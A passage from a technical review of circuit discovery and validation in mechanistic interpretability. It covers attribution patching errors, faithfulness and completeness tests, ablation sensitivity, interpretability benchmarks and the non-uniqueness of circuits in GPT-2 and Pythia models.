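EAP shares a weakness with contrastive pruning, because its score is zero when the clean and corrupted activations are the same. This does little extra harm when EAP is run before path patching or Edge Pruning, since both also replace clean activations with corrupted ones. The mistakes that matter are those where the first stage discards something the second would have kept.

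Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways gradient estimates make such mistakes. One occurs when a head's attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of it is already on one token. Suppose the attention weight is a sigmoid of a matching score, and the score falls from 6 on the clean prompt to −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02 because the sigmoid is almost flat at 6.

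The other mistake occurs when two effects nearly cancel. A head might raise the logit difference by 1 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is 1 instead of 0.9, the head's estimated total effect is zero.

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recalculating the attention weights before using gradients for the rest of the model. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

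Vanilla and contrastive pruning use no gradients, so they avoid both errors, but unlike EAP, they don't account for how sensitive later layers are to a head's output. Neither Andersen and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested the other's filter, so their results don't show which filter loses fewer important heads.

### When is a cheap first stage safe?

A loose threshold is safer than a strict one. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers can catch false positives by testing the selected components directly, but can find false negatives only by testing what the filter discarded. Keeping twice as many heads as necessary slows the second stage, but discarding one S-inhibition head can leave the circuit incomplete. Stopping at the cliff point with the best balance of performance and size is therefore risky, because it favours a small merged set over high recall.

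Researchers can also check the discarded components without testing each one. Kramár and colleagues swap the activations of random subsets of components and measure the effect. For every discarded component, they compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any missed effect. More samples make the bound tighter. The bound relies on the effects of components roughly adding up, which isn't the case for backup heads.

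For gradient-based filters, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a reliability score for individual estimates:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|),

where δ is the change in activation and H contains the second derivatives of the model's output score. R compares the largest term that the linear estimate ignores with the estimate itself. If the estimate is 0.2 and the missing term is −0.3, R is 1.5 and the corrected estimate is −0.1, so even the sign was wrong. Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with the cheap estimate, flagging those with a high R, and correcting only those. Calculating R already requires the missing term, however, so flagging saves compute only if the correction is something more expensive, such as their multi-step version or a real swap.

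The pruning scores can't be checked this way because they don't predict an effect on the answer. For APP, researchers can compare the merged set with a full search on a small model, as Andersen and colleagues did, but good recall there doesn't guarantee good recall elsewhere. On IOI, for example, the merged set's recall was 90% in GPT-2 Small and 53% in GPT-2 Large. In models too large for a full search, swapping random subsets of the discarded heads would be a more direct test.

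## How is a discovered circuit validated?

The components a search returns may not be the ones the model uses, so researchers test the circuit by intervening on the model. They run the circuit without the rest of the model, run the rest without the circuit, or compare the circuit with other sets of components of the same size. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the result often depends on what replaces the missing components.

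### Faithfulness and its zero point

Wang and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing its average logit difference, F(C), with the full model's, F(M). A faithful circuit has a small gap |F(M) − F(C)|. For their 26-head IOI circuit, the gap is 0.46.

Many papers, including the one by Andersen and colleagues, report the plain ratio F(C)/F(M) instead. A normalised score measures from the corrupted baseline, F(corrupted), which is the full model's logit difference on the corrupted prompt:

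normalised score = (F(C) − F(corrupted)) / (F(M) − F(corrupted)).

CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, uses this version (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on a corrupted prompt that favours the other name, while the circuit's is 2.8. The plain ratio is 2.8/3.5 = 80%. The normalised score is (2.8 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 6.3/7 = 90%. The two measures differ more for weaker circuits:

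| Circuit's logit difference | Plain ratio | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| −3.5 | −100% | 0% |

A circuit that does not distinguish between the two names still scores 50% on the normalised scale. If the model favours neither name on the corrupted prompt, the baseline is 0 and the measures give the same score.

The plain ratio can make a circuit look better than it is when the model scores above zero without any working heads, as may happen on induction. The nine-head vanilla set scores 48.95%. If the model scores the same with no working heads, measuring from that baseline would give the vanilla set 0% and lower the contrastive set's score from 89% to about 79%.

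### Completeness, minimality and necessity

A faithful circuit can leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to do the task. C₁ is perfectly faithful by itself, but it is only half of the mechanism. Their completeness test therefore damages the circuit and the model in the same way and checks that they still match. For every subset K of the circuit,

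|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

If K is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole kinds of head, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. A greedy search for the subset K with the largest gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The subsets with large gaps mixed several kinds of head in ways the researchers usually could not interpret.

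The 13-head circuit comes closer to the full model's score than the 26-head one, so choosing by faithfulness alone would select the 13-head circuit even though it is less complete. It fails even the easier completeness tests because it has no backup name movers.

Minimality requires every component v to matter in at least some situation. For each v, there must be a set K of other components for which

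|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

The set K is needed because parts of a circuit can be redundant. If a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing part of C₁ changes nothing until C₂ has been removed. For every head in the IOI circuit, the researchers found a K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This standard is lenient because they could choose a different K for each head.

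Necessity is simpler to test. Removing the circuit from the intact model should make the behaviour fail. Completeness implies necessity, because K can be the whole circuit. In the example above, C₁ fails the necessity test because C₂ takes over. But a set can pass just by containing one indispensable part. GPT-2 Small can't do the IOI task without its first MLP block, so a "circuit" consisting only of that block would pass. Also testing faithfulness would rule it out, because the block can't do the task alone.

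### Comparing a circuit with random sets and published circuits

A large circuit may perform well simply because it keeps most of the model. To check for this, researchers draw random sets of the same size and calculate

z = (F(C) − average F of random sets) / (standard deviation of F over random sets).

If the circuit's logit difference is 2.8 and the random sets average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, z is 8.

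Seth and colleagues found IOI circuits that kept about 70% of the components in each of several models. The circuits for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B had perfect normalised scores when the excluded parts kept their corrupted activations. But the GPT-2 circuit had only 2.1 times the logit difference of a random set of the same size, and the Gemma circuit only 1.2 times. Very small circuits beat random sets easily, because nearly all random sets of that size fail. A harder comparison is with a set chosen by a ranking that takes little compute, such as the size of the weights.

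Recall measures the fraction of a published circuit's heads that a discovered set contains. A small set is unlikely to reach high recall by chance, but high recall doesn't establish that the published circuit is correct or that the heads outside it are useless. A set with low recall may still perform the task.

Seth and colleagues compared six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Recall is the share of 15 well-known IOI heads that appear among each method's 15 highest-ranked components. The other two columns give normalised scores for the whole circuit, with corrupted activations or zeros replacing the excluded parts.

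| Method | Score with corrupted activations | Score with zeros | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG (EAP with averaged gradients) | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP (EAP with an adaptive gradient path) | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |
| IBCircuit (a learned mask) | 0.490 | 0.709 | 33% |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

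CD-T scores well on both measures of faithfulness, although its recall is zero. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLP blocks, and the other three are heads outside the well-known set. The full circuit is much larger than 15 components and may include the well-known heads further down the ranking, so CD-T did not necessarily find a separate mechanism.

### Models with a known mechanism

Recall is more informative when the reference circuit is known to be correct, which researchers can ensure by building the mechanism into the model. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which heads and MLP blocks perform each step.

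Compiled weights differ from those a model learns in training. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore describes 85 "semi-synthetic" transformers, which start from Tracr programs but learn their weights. Training encourages each component in the circuit to have the same causal effect as its counterpart in the compiled model. Another model, with six layers of four heads each, implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

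Even a known circuit can be hard to use as a reference. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted InterpBench circuits from lists of components into lists of connections. Copying only the listed connections would have lost part of the computation, so they kept every outgoing connection from each retained component. In one model, this turned 30 connections into 587. A method's recall and precision could differ greatly depending on which version of the circuit is used as the reference.

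These models are also small and perform artificial tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead compares methods on language models such as GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose complete mechanisms are unknown. It has one leaderboard for finding circuits and another for finding the variables that a model represents internally. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but its official result comes from private test data.

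The circuit leaderboard scores each method on circuits of several sizes. Researchers submit either the circuits themselves or a score for every component, from which the benchmark can build them. The method's score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Suppose method A's circuits have faithfulness 0.6, 0.9 and 1 when they keep 25%, 50% and 100% of the model, and method B's have 0.2, 0.9 and 1. If both curves start at zero and straight lines join the points, the areas are about 0.74 for A and 0.64 for B. The methods tie at 50%, but A has the larger area because its 25% circuit is more faithful.

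Scoring this way would help in comparing vanilla and contrastive pruning, which stopped at different numbers of heads. A comparison of their rankings by area over all circuit sizes would not depend on a cliff point.

Arad and colleagues report that combining the scores of several methods and removing components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well on circuits in the benchmark's 2025 shared task. High scores need careful interpretation, though, because circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's also increase the area. This is how masks trained from EAP scores could reach 2.37 on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

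### How much do scores depend on the ablation?

Miller and colleagues listed six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- the parts they divide the model into, such as heads, MLP blocks or neurons
- whether they ablate whole components, connections, or complete paths from input to output
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average, or an activation from another prompt
- whether they ablate every token position or only some
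- whether they damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether they change the circuit or everything outside it

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. This lets a retained head influence every later part of the model, including through connections that the circuit leaves out.

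Some tests that sound equivalent differ in which connections can carry clean information. A researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. Both should reproduce the full model's answer. But restoring clean activations may let clean information pass through connections outside the circuit, which corrupting all the outside connections prevents. Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation helps define the task the circuit must perform, so a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the test.

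In newer models too, a circuit's score can depend on what replaces the activations of the excluded parts. Seth and colleagues tested EAP-IG's circuits for IOI in six models from different families. All scored at least 0.914 when the excluded parts had corrupted activations, but with zeros the scores ranged from 0.244 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.000 in Phi-2. The choice can also reverse a comparison between methods. EAP-GP scores higher than IBCircuit with corrupted activations (1.000 to 0.490) but lower with zeros (0.217 to 0.709).

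Their most extreme example is a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with corrupted ones, it recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When those activations were set to zero instead, its normalised score was −2.61, so the model was less inclined to refuse a harmful request than the full model was to refuse a harmless one. Limiting the score to the range from 0 to 1 would have hidden this reversal.

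### Statistical tests of published circuits

Faithfulness scores have no natural threshold for accepting a circuit, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit.

Equivalence requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a prompt, the hypothesis is

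|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. This is very strict. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.4 on every prompt would fail against a model with 3.5, although its plain ratio is 97%.

Independence is a strong form of necessity. After researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score. The remaining model could perform badly and still fail this test if it did slightly better on the prompts where the full model scores highest.

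Shi and colleagues test minimality by removing each connection in the circuit and measuring how much the score changes. To decide whether a change is large enough to matter, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the connections it added. They assume the random path is useless, so repeating this procedure shows how much change to expect from removing an unnecessary connection. The circuit fails the test if removing even one of its original connections changes the score by no more than that.

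They tested two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Each test starts by assuming that the circuit is ideal, so a pass means only that the test found no significant fault. More data could turn a pass into a fail. A circuit that fails can still be useful. Shi and colleagues found that all four circuits were far from random. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

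The IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that each head matters in some situation. Shi and colleagues tested connections, and a necessary head can have unnecessary connections.

Later results show that passing or failing these tests is weak evidence of whether a circuit gives the same answers as the full model. Geng and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit matched the model's answer on 99% of test prompts, even though it had failed all three tests. The docstring circuit had passed the minimality test but matched on only 34%.

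### Can the worse circuit get the higher score?

Sensitivity to ablation would matter less if faithfulness always ranked circuits correctly. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether it does on fourteen tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings, acronyms (predicting the letters of an acronym) and ten tasks from InterpBench. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so a larger circuit could not score higher just by keeping more of the model.

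Each circuit S received two scores. On 100 validation prompts, its faithfulness was

F(S) = −average KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions,

so a higher F means closer predictions. On 100 different test prompts, its behavioural score Q was the share of answers that matched the full model's, mistakes included. For Greater-Than, Q was instead the share of answers with a valid year. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F.

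In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues created circuits without a search method, by swapping between one component and 75% of a reference circuit for components from outside it. They then compared the edited circuits in pairs. When activations from other prompts replaced the excluded signals, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks.

On Greater-Than, changing the replacement from resampling to zero ablation raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. When zero ablation misranked a pair, the circuit with the higher F was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Zero ablation was more reliable than mean ablation in comparisons of the original IOI circuit with edited versions, where it misranked 3.9% of pairs and mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

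The second experiment used circuits that four automatic methods had found: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over connections. These are the misranking rates on the language-model tasks, with the average loss in Q for misranked pairs, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
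| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The reversal rates under resampling are high, from 13.2% to 24.4%, but the losses are small. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sources of replacement activations. On a task with one answer per prompt, that gives 300 answers, so one changed answer moves Q by 0.33 points, and an average loss of one or two points amounts to three to six answers. The rates include every reversal, however small, so some reversals may be sampling noise.

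Noise cannot explain all of the reversals. Among the hand-edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, 333 of about 50,500 pairs (0.7%) had a reversal of at least five points under resampling, compared with 10,607 (21%) under zero ablation. Changing the faithfulness measure did not fix the problem. Under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of the discovered circuits, and the difference in probability misranked 17.6%.

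Some of the disagreement between F and Q also follows from their definitions, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Circuit A gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.90 and 0.10. F favours A because its KL divergence from the model is much smaller, while Q favours B because it has the same top answer as the model.

Q is also measured under intervention, because it comes from running each circuit with resampled activations outside it. The jump on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits very differently, but not that resampling gives the true order. A circuit could also match every answer without using the model's mechanism.

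Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs changes how the components behave. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that F misranked on both the validation and test prompts, with a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the excluded signals to their values in the intact model, without changing the circuits.

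This reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically the inputs to a single component. The excluded signals can therefore determine which circuit scores higher.

But the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted a success if any of them corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, so 96% is not the chance that a given restoration will help. To judge how much the 96% matters, we would also need to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. Restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute, so Geng and colleagues use the procedure for diagnosis and do not propose it as a new score.

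### MechRL and CircuitKIT

Since no single score is reliable, two projects from 2026 run several tests together. In May, Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program by reinforcement learning to remove connections from GPT-2 Small. After training on versions of IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings, the program found circuits for seven new tasks without further training. Khadka measures faithfulness as

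f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. An empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

Removing the discovered circuits from the full model left f between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour failed, as expected if the circuits are necessary for it. Random circuits of the same size also had an f of about zero. For the six tasks with published components, the discovered circuits contained most or all of those components, including 7 of 7 for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement.

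The last check is weaker than it appears. Each head in GPT-2 Small has more than 400 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and the pronoun circuit keeps 628. A random selection of 628 connections would include about eight per head, so if one surviving connection is enough for a component to count as recovered, a random circuit would pass nearly every time.

The checks also don't test whether a circuit is minimal. For gendered pronouns, ACDC found a circuit with 67 connections and an f of 0.94, while the 628-connection circuit has an f of 0.997. Both are faithful, but the second is more than nine times as large. Khadka acknowledges that ACDC usually finds smaller circuits and attributes this to training one program for many tasks.

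Khadka left out induction because finding a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate connections, half of the total. Path patching needed only 22 heads for induction, but Andersen and colleagues leave the MLP blocks running and score only the gap between two tokens. Khadka replaces connections to MLP blocks as well and compares the whole set of predictions.

CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July, has six standard tests:

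| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Patching | normalised score with corrupted activations outside the circuit |
| Ablation | normalised score with zeros or averages outside the circuit |
| Stability | overlap between circuits found from different samples of prompts |
| Robustness | score on altered prompts divided by score on the originals |
| Baselines | performance compared with random sets and sets with the largest weights |
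| Generalisation | score on a related task divided by score on the original task |

None of CircuitKIT's six tests removes the circuit from an otherwise intact model, so CircuitKIT lacks the necessity test that MechRL includes. Neither project includes the hardest of Wang and colleagues' original tests, a search for subsets that expose an incomplete circuit.

### Which tests have researchers run on pruned heads?

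Vanilla and contrastive pruning have undergone only some of these tests. Andersen and colleagues judged their sets of heads by performance, size and recall. The available evidence on the other tests comes mostly from related methods.

| Test | Vanilla and contrastive sets | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | yes, as a plain ratio with corrupted activations | node pruning reports accuracy and KL divergence |
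| Recall | yes, against path patching | Edge Pruning recovered two compiled circuits |
| Minimality | size only | path patching removes many of the merged heads |
| Necessity | no published result | switching off heads in causal head gating lowered performance |
| Completeness | no published result | Wang and colleagues' tests on the IOI circuit |
| Random sets of equal size | no published performance | random removal did far worse than learned gates on general text |
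| Other ablations | no published result | results from CircuitKIT and the misranking study |

The merged sets are not minimal on at least one task. On Greater-Than, path patching removed 19 heads from the merged set and performance rose slightly.

The missing ablation tests matter because a set of components can be faithful under patching even when the model performs poorly with the other components removed. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using various rankings and tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Sets chosen by Wanda or by weight size were faithful when the excluded parts kept corrupted activations, but removing those parts left the model with about 50% of its original accuracy, no better than random pruning. Across ten rankings, higher patching faithfulness went with worse accuracy after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result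 comes from one model, one task and one random seed, but it is relevant to Andersen and colleagues because they also test their sets with corrupted activations in place of the removed heads.

The circuit for Geng and colleagues' acronym task is the closest match to a pruned set because it consists of whole heads. Among edited versions of this eight-head circuit, the misranking rate was 7.8% under resampling, 20.2% under mean ablation and 33.8% under zero ablation. So the ranking of two pruned sets with similar scores could easily depend on the ablation method.

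Most of the missing tests would take little compute on GPT-2 Small. Researchers could remove the 22 contrastive IOI heads from the full model to test necessity, and disable the name movers in both the set and the model as a first test of completeness. They could also compare each set with a hundred random sets of the same size. The nine-head vanilla set for induction seems the most likely to fail that comparison.

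## Is there a single minimal circuit to find?

Validation tests evaluate one circuit at a time, and several different circuits for the same task can pass them. Pretrained models appear to contain many such circuits, which differ in detail but often share core components. This matters when comparing vanilla and contrastive pruning, because recall counts a reference head as missed even if the pruned set contains another head that does the same job.

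### Minimal and minimum circuits

A circuit is minimal if it works and none of its parts is dispensable. It is a minimum circuit if no smaller circuit works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

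The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six components with XOR. Pairs of equal components cancel, so the output is x₂.

| Circuit | What happens when components are removed | Name |
|---|---|---|
| all six | removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ does not | quasi-minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | removing any one breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not | locally minimal |
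| v₂, v₄ | removing either or both breaks it | minimal |
| v₁ | no smaller circuit works | minimum |

The last two circuits share no components, so if a researcher used one as the reference, the other would have a recall of zero. Even a minimum circuit may not be unique. In the earlier IOI example, where heads A and B can each detect the repeated name and head C copies the other name, {A, C} and {B, C} are both minimum circuits.

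Many automatic searches try removing one component at a time and leave it out if the circuit still works. In the toy network, such a search removes v₆ but then cannot remove any one of the remaining five components, although v₁ alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating the search until it can remove nothing more guarantees only a locally minimal circuit. Repeating it this way could take about 10,000 tests for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads.

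A single pass finds a minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never makes it fail. Tests on attention heads aren't always monotonic, because some heads lower the right answer's score. On Greater-Than, for example, Andersen and colleagues' merged set misses their 75% target, but the smaller set that path patching selects from it meets the target.

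Without monotonicity, confirming that a circuit is minimal can require testing every subset of its heads. The 21-head IOI circuit has about two million subsets. Stopping at a cliff point gives a quasi-minimal set at best, because many of the remaining heads may be unnecessary.

### How hard is the search?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. One version of the problem is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that matches the network's output on a given input. They proved that many versions are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

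The search remains hard even in shallow networks. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty either. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method for some of these problems can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find, because binary search needs a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, or about eight for 144 heads.

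These proofs concern the worst case in multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. They imply that researchers shouldn't expect a fast method that works on every network, but finding the smallest IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small could still be feasible.

Hadad and colleagues propose a way to find a minimum circuit when the test is monotonic. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. In the example with heads A, B and C, the minimal blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}. A working circuit must contain at least one member of each, so the smallest set of components that does so is a minimum circuit. Finding that set is NP-hard, but existing software often does it quickly.

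The test becomes monotonic if the circuit must match the model for every input in a continuous region and for every replacement activation those inputs can produce. Proving this is slow. Certifying only the first requirement took about ten minutes per circuit on a small handwritten-digit network, compared with 0.3 seconds for checking sample inputs. The experiments all used small vision networks, and current verification tools can't handle large language models.

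### How many circuits can one network contain?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR perfectly, and so did 85 different circuits within it. The researchers also found 25 ways to interpret neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations exactly.

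They then started from two possible algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1, and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1, or only the second. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly when the researchers intervened on corresponding parts of the algorithm and the network, and there were 159 ways to match them up.

Some of the 85 circuits may be copies of others with unnecessary neurons added, because the test measured accuracy rather than size. That would not explain why two different algorithms fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, or adopt stricter criteria if they want a unique one.

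### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in five pretrained Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' training text is public, so researchers can count how often each token appears in it.

The task is a longer form of induction. A prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the first five tokens again, after which the model should predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with other random tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, or from all four as a control, and matched the bands for word length. Only word frequency varied between the bands, while the rule for finding the answer stayed the same.

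Running ACDC on three freshly generated datasets for each combination of five models and five conditions produced 75 circuits. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The core in the last column contains only the connections found in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Share of circuit's accuracy from core |
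|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

In the largest model, two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.37 would share only about 54% of their connections. Circuits from the same word-frequency band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on new prompts. Circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own, so the low overlap doesn't show that the model copies common and rare words differently.

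The averages don't show a large difference in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92% accuracy on the two higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher bands reached only 72% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the low-frequency circuits being larger and tending to include the connections in the high-frequency ones. The high-frequency circuits may have the same mechanism as the low-frequency ones, but they can't fully replace them.

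Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a much better core. In models with more than 70 million parameters, this set closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the stricter core and the full circuit. The smallest model did the task correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, which made its estimate unstable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report adding "band-specific" connections to the strict core. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the original band. This may not be a separate test, because in all five models the improvement on the original band equals the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit. That would happen if they had added every connection outside the core, not only those unique to one band, and so rebuilt the complete circuit.

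Two other results are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a prompt in another band, models above 70 million parameters gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The success rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This test doesn't depend on which connections ACDC selected.

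Removing each circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. If the model had two complete and separate circuits, removing one should have left the other working. The 75 circuits are therefore more likely to be overlapping variants than independent mechanisms.

### Why a set of heads faces a weaker test

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one selected connection. If the search selected one of a head's 100 connections to later components, edge-level evaluation keeps only that one, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

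In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the strict core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A researcher who used only the source-level test could conclude that the core was nearly sufficient, even though most of the performance came from connections outside it.

Vanilla and contrastive pruning are evaluated with the weaker test because they keep or remove whole heads. When Andersen and colleagues evaluate a pruned set, each retained head's clean output can reach all later heads and MLP blocks, as well as the logits. This is a reasonable test of whether certain heads are sufficient while the MLP blocks keep running, since that claim does not specify connections. But a high score does not show how the heads work together, and two sets with the same score may depend on different connections.

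### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms to check that the method could detect a functional difference between bands, since finding none would otherwise mean little. The first token of the prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the context and give an answer it memorised in training.

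The researchers trained ten models, each with four layers of four attention heads, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, disabling the heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. This confirmed that the rules used different components before any circuit search was run.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where attention and MLP blocks have such clearly separate roles.

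The researchers repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are". Circuits again differed in structure but transferred well, and their advantage on their own band was at most 1.9 percentage points. Unlike in the main analysis, rare words did not tend to produce larger circuits.

The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC treated each connection as either present or absent at every token position, so bands could still use the same connection at different positions. The circuits also leave out the features inside each component. In the copying task, the smallest difference the transfer test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Three runs per condition give only a rough estimate of the variation, but extracting the 75 circuits already took about 736 GPU-hours.

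ACDC's circuits are also not guaranteed to be minimal, so some connections that vary between runs may be unnecessary rather than alternative ways to do the same job. The strict core's poor performance suggests that at least some are alternatives, because each run's complete circuit included enough of them to work.

### What changes with the prompts?

A new sample of prompts can change the circuit that is found, even when the wording stays the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces part of this instability to EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. A new method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change over that step.

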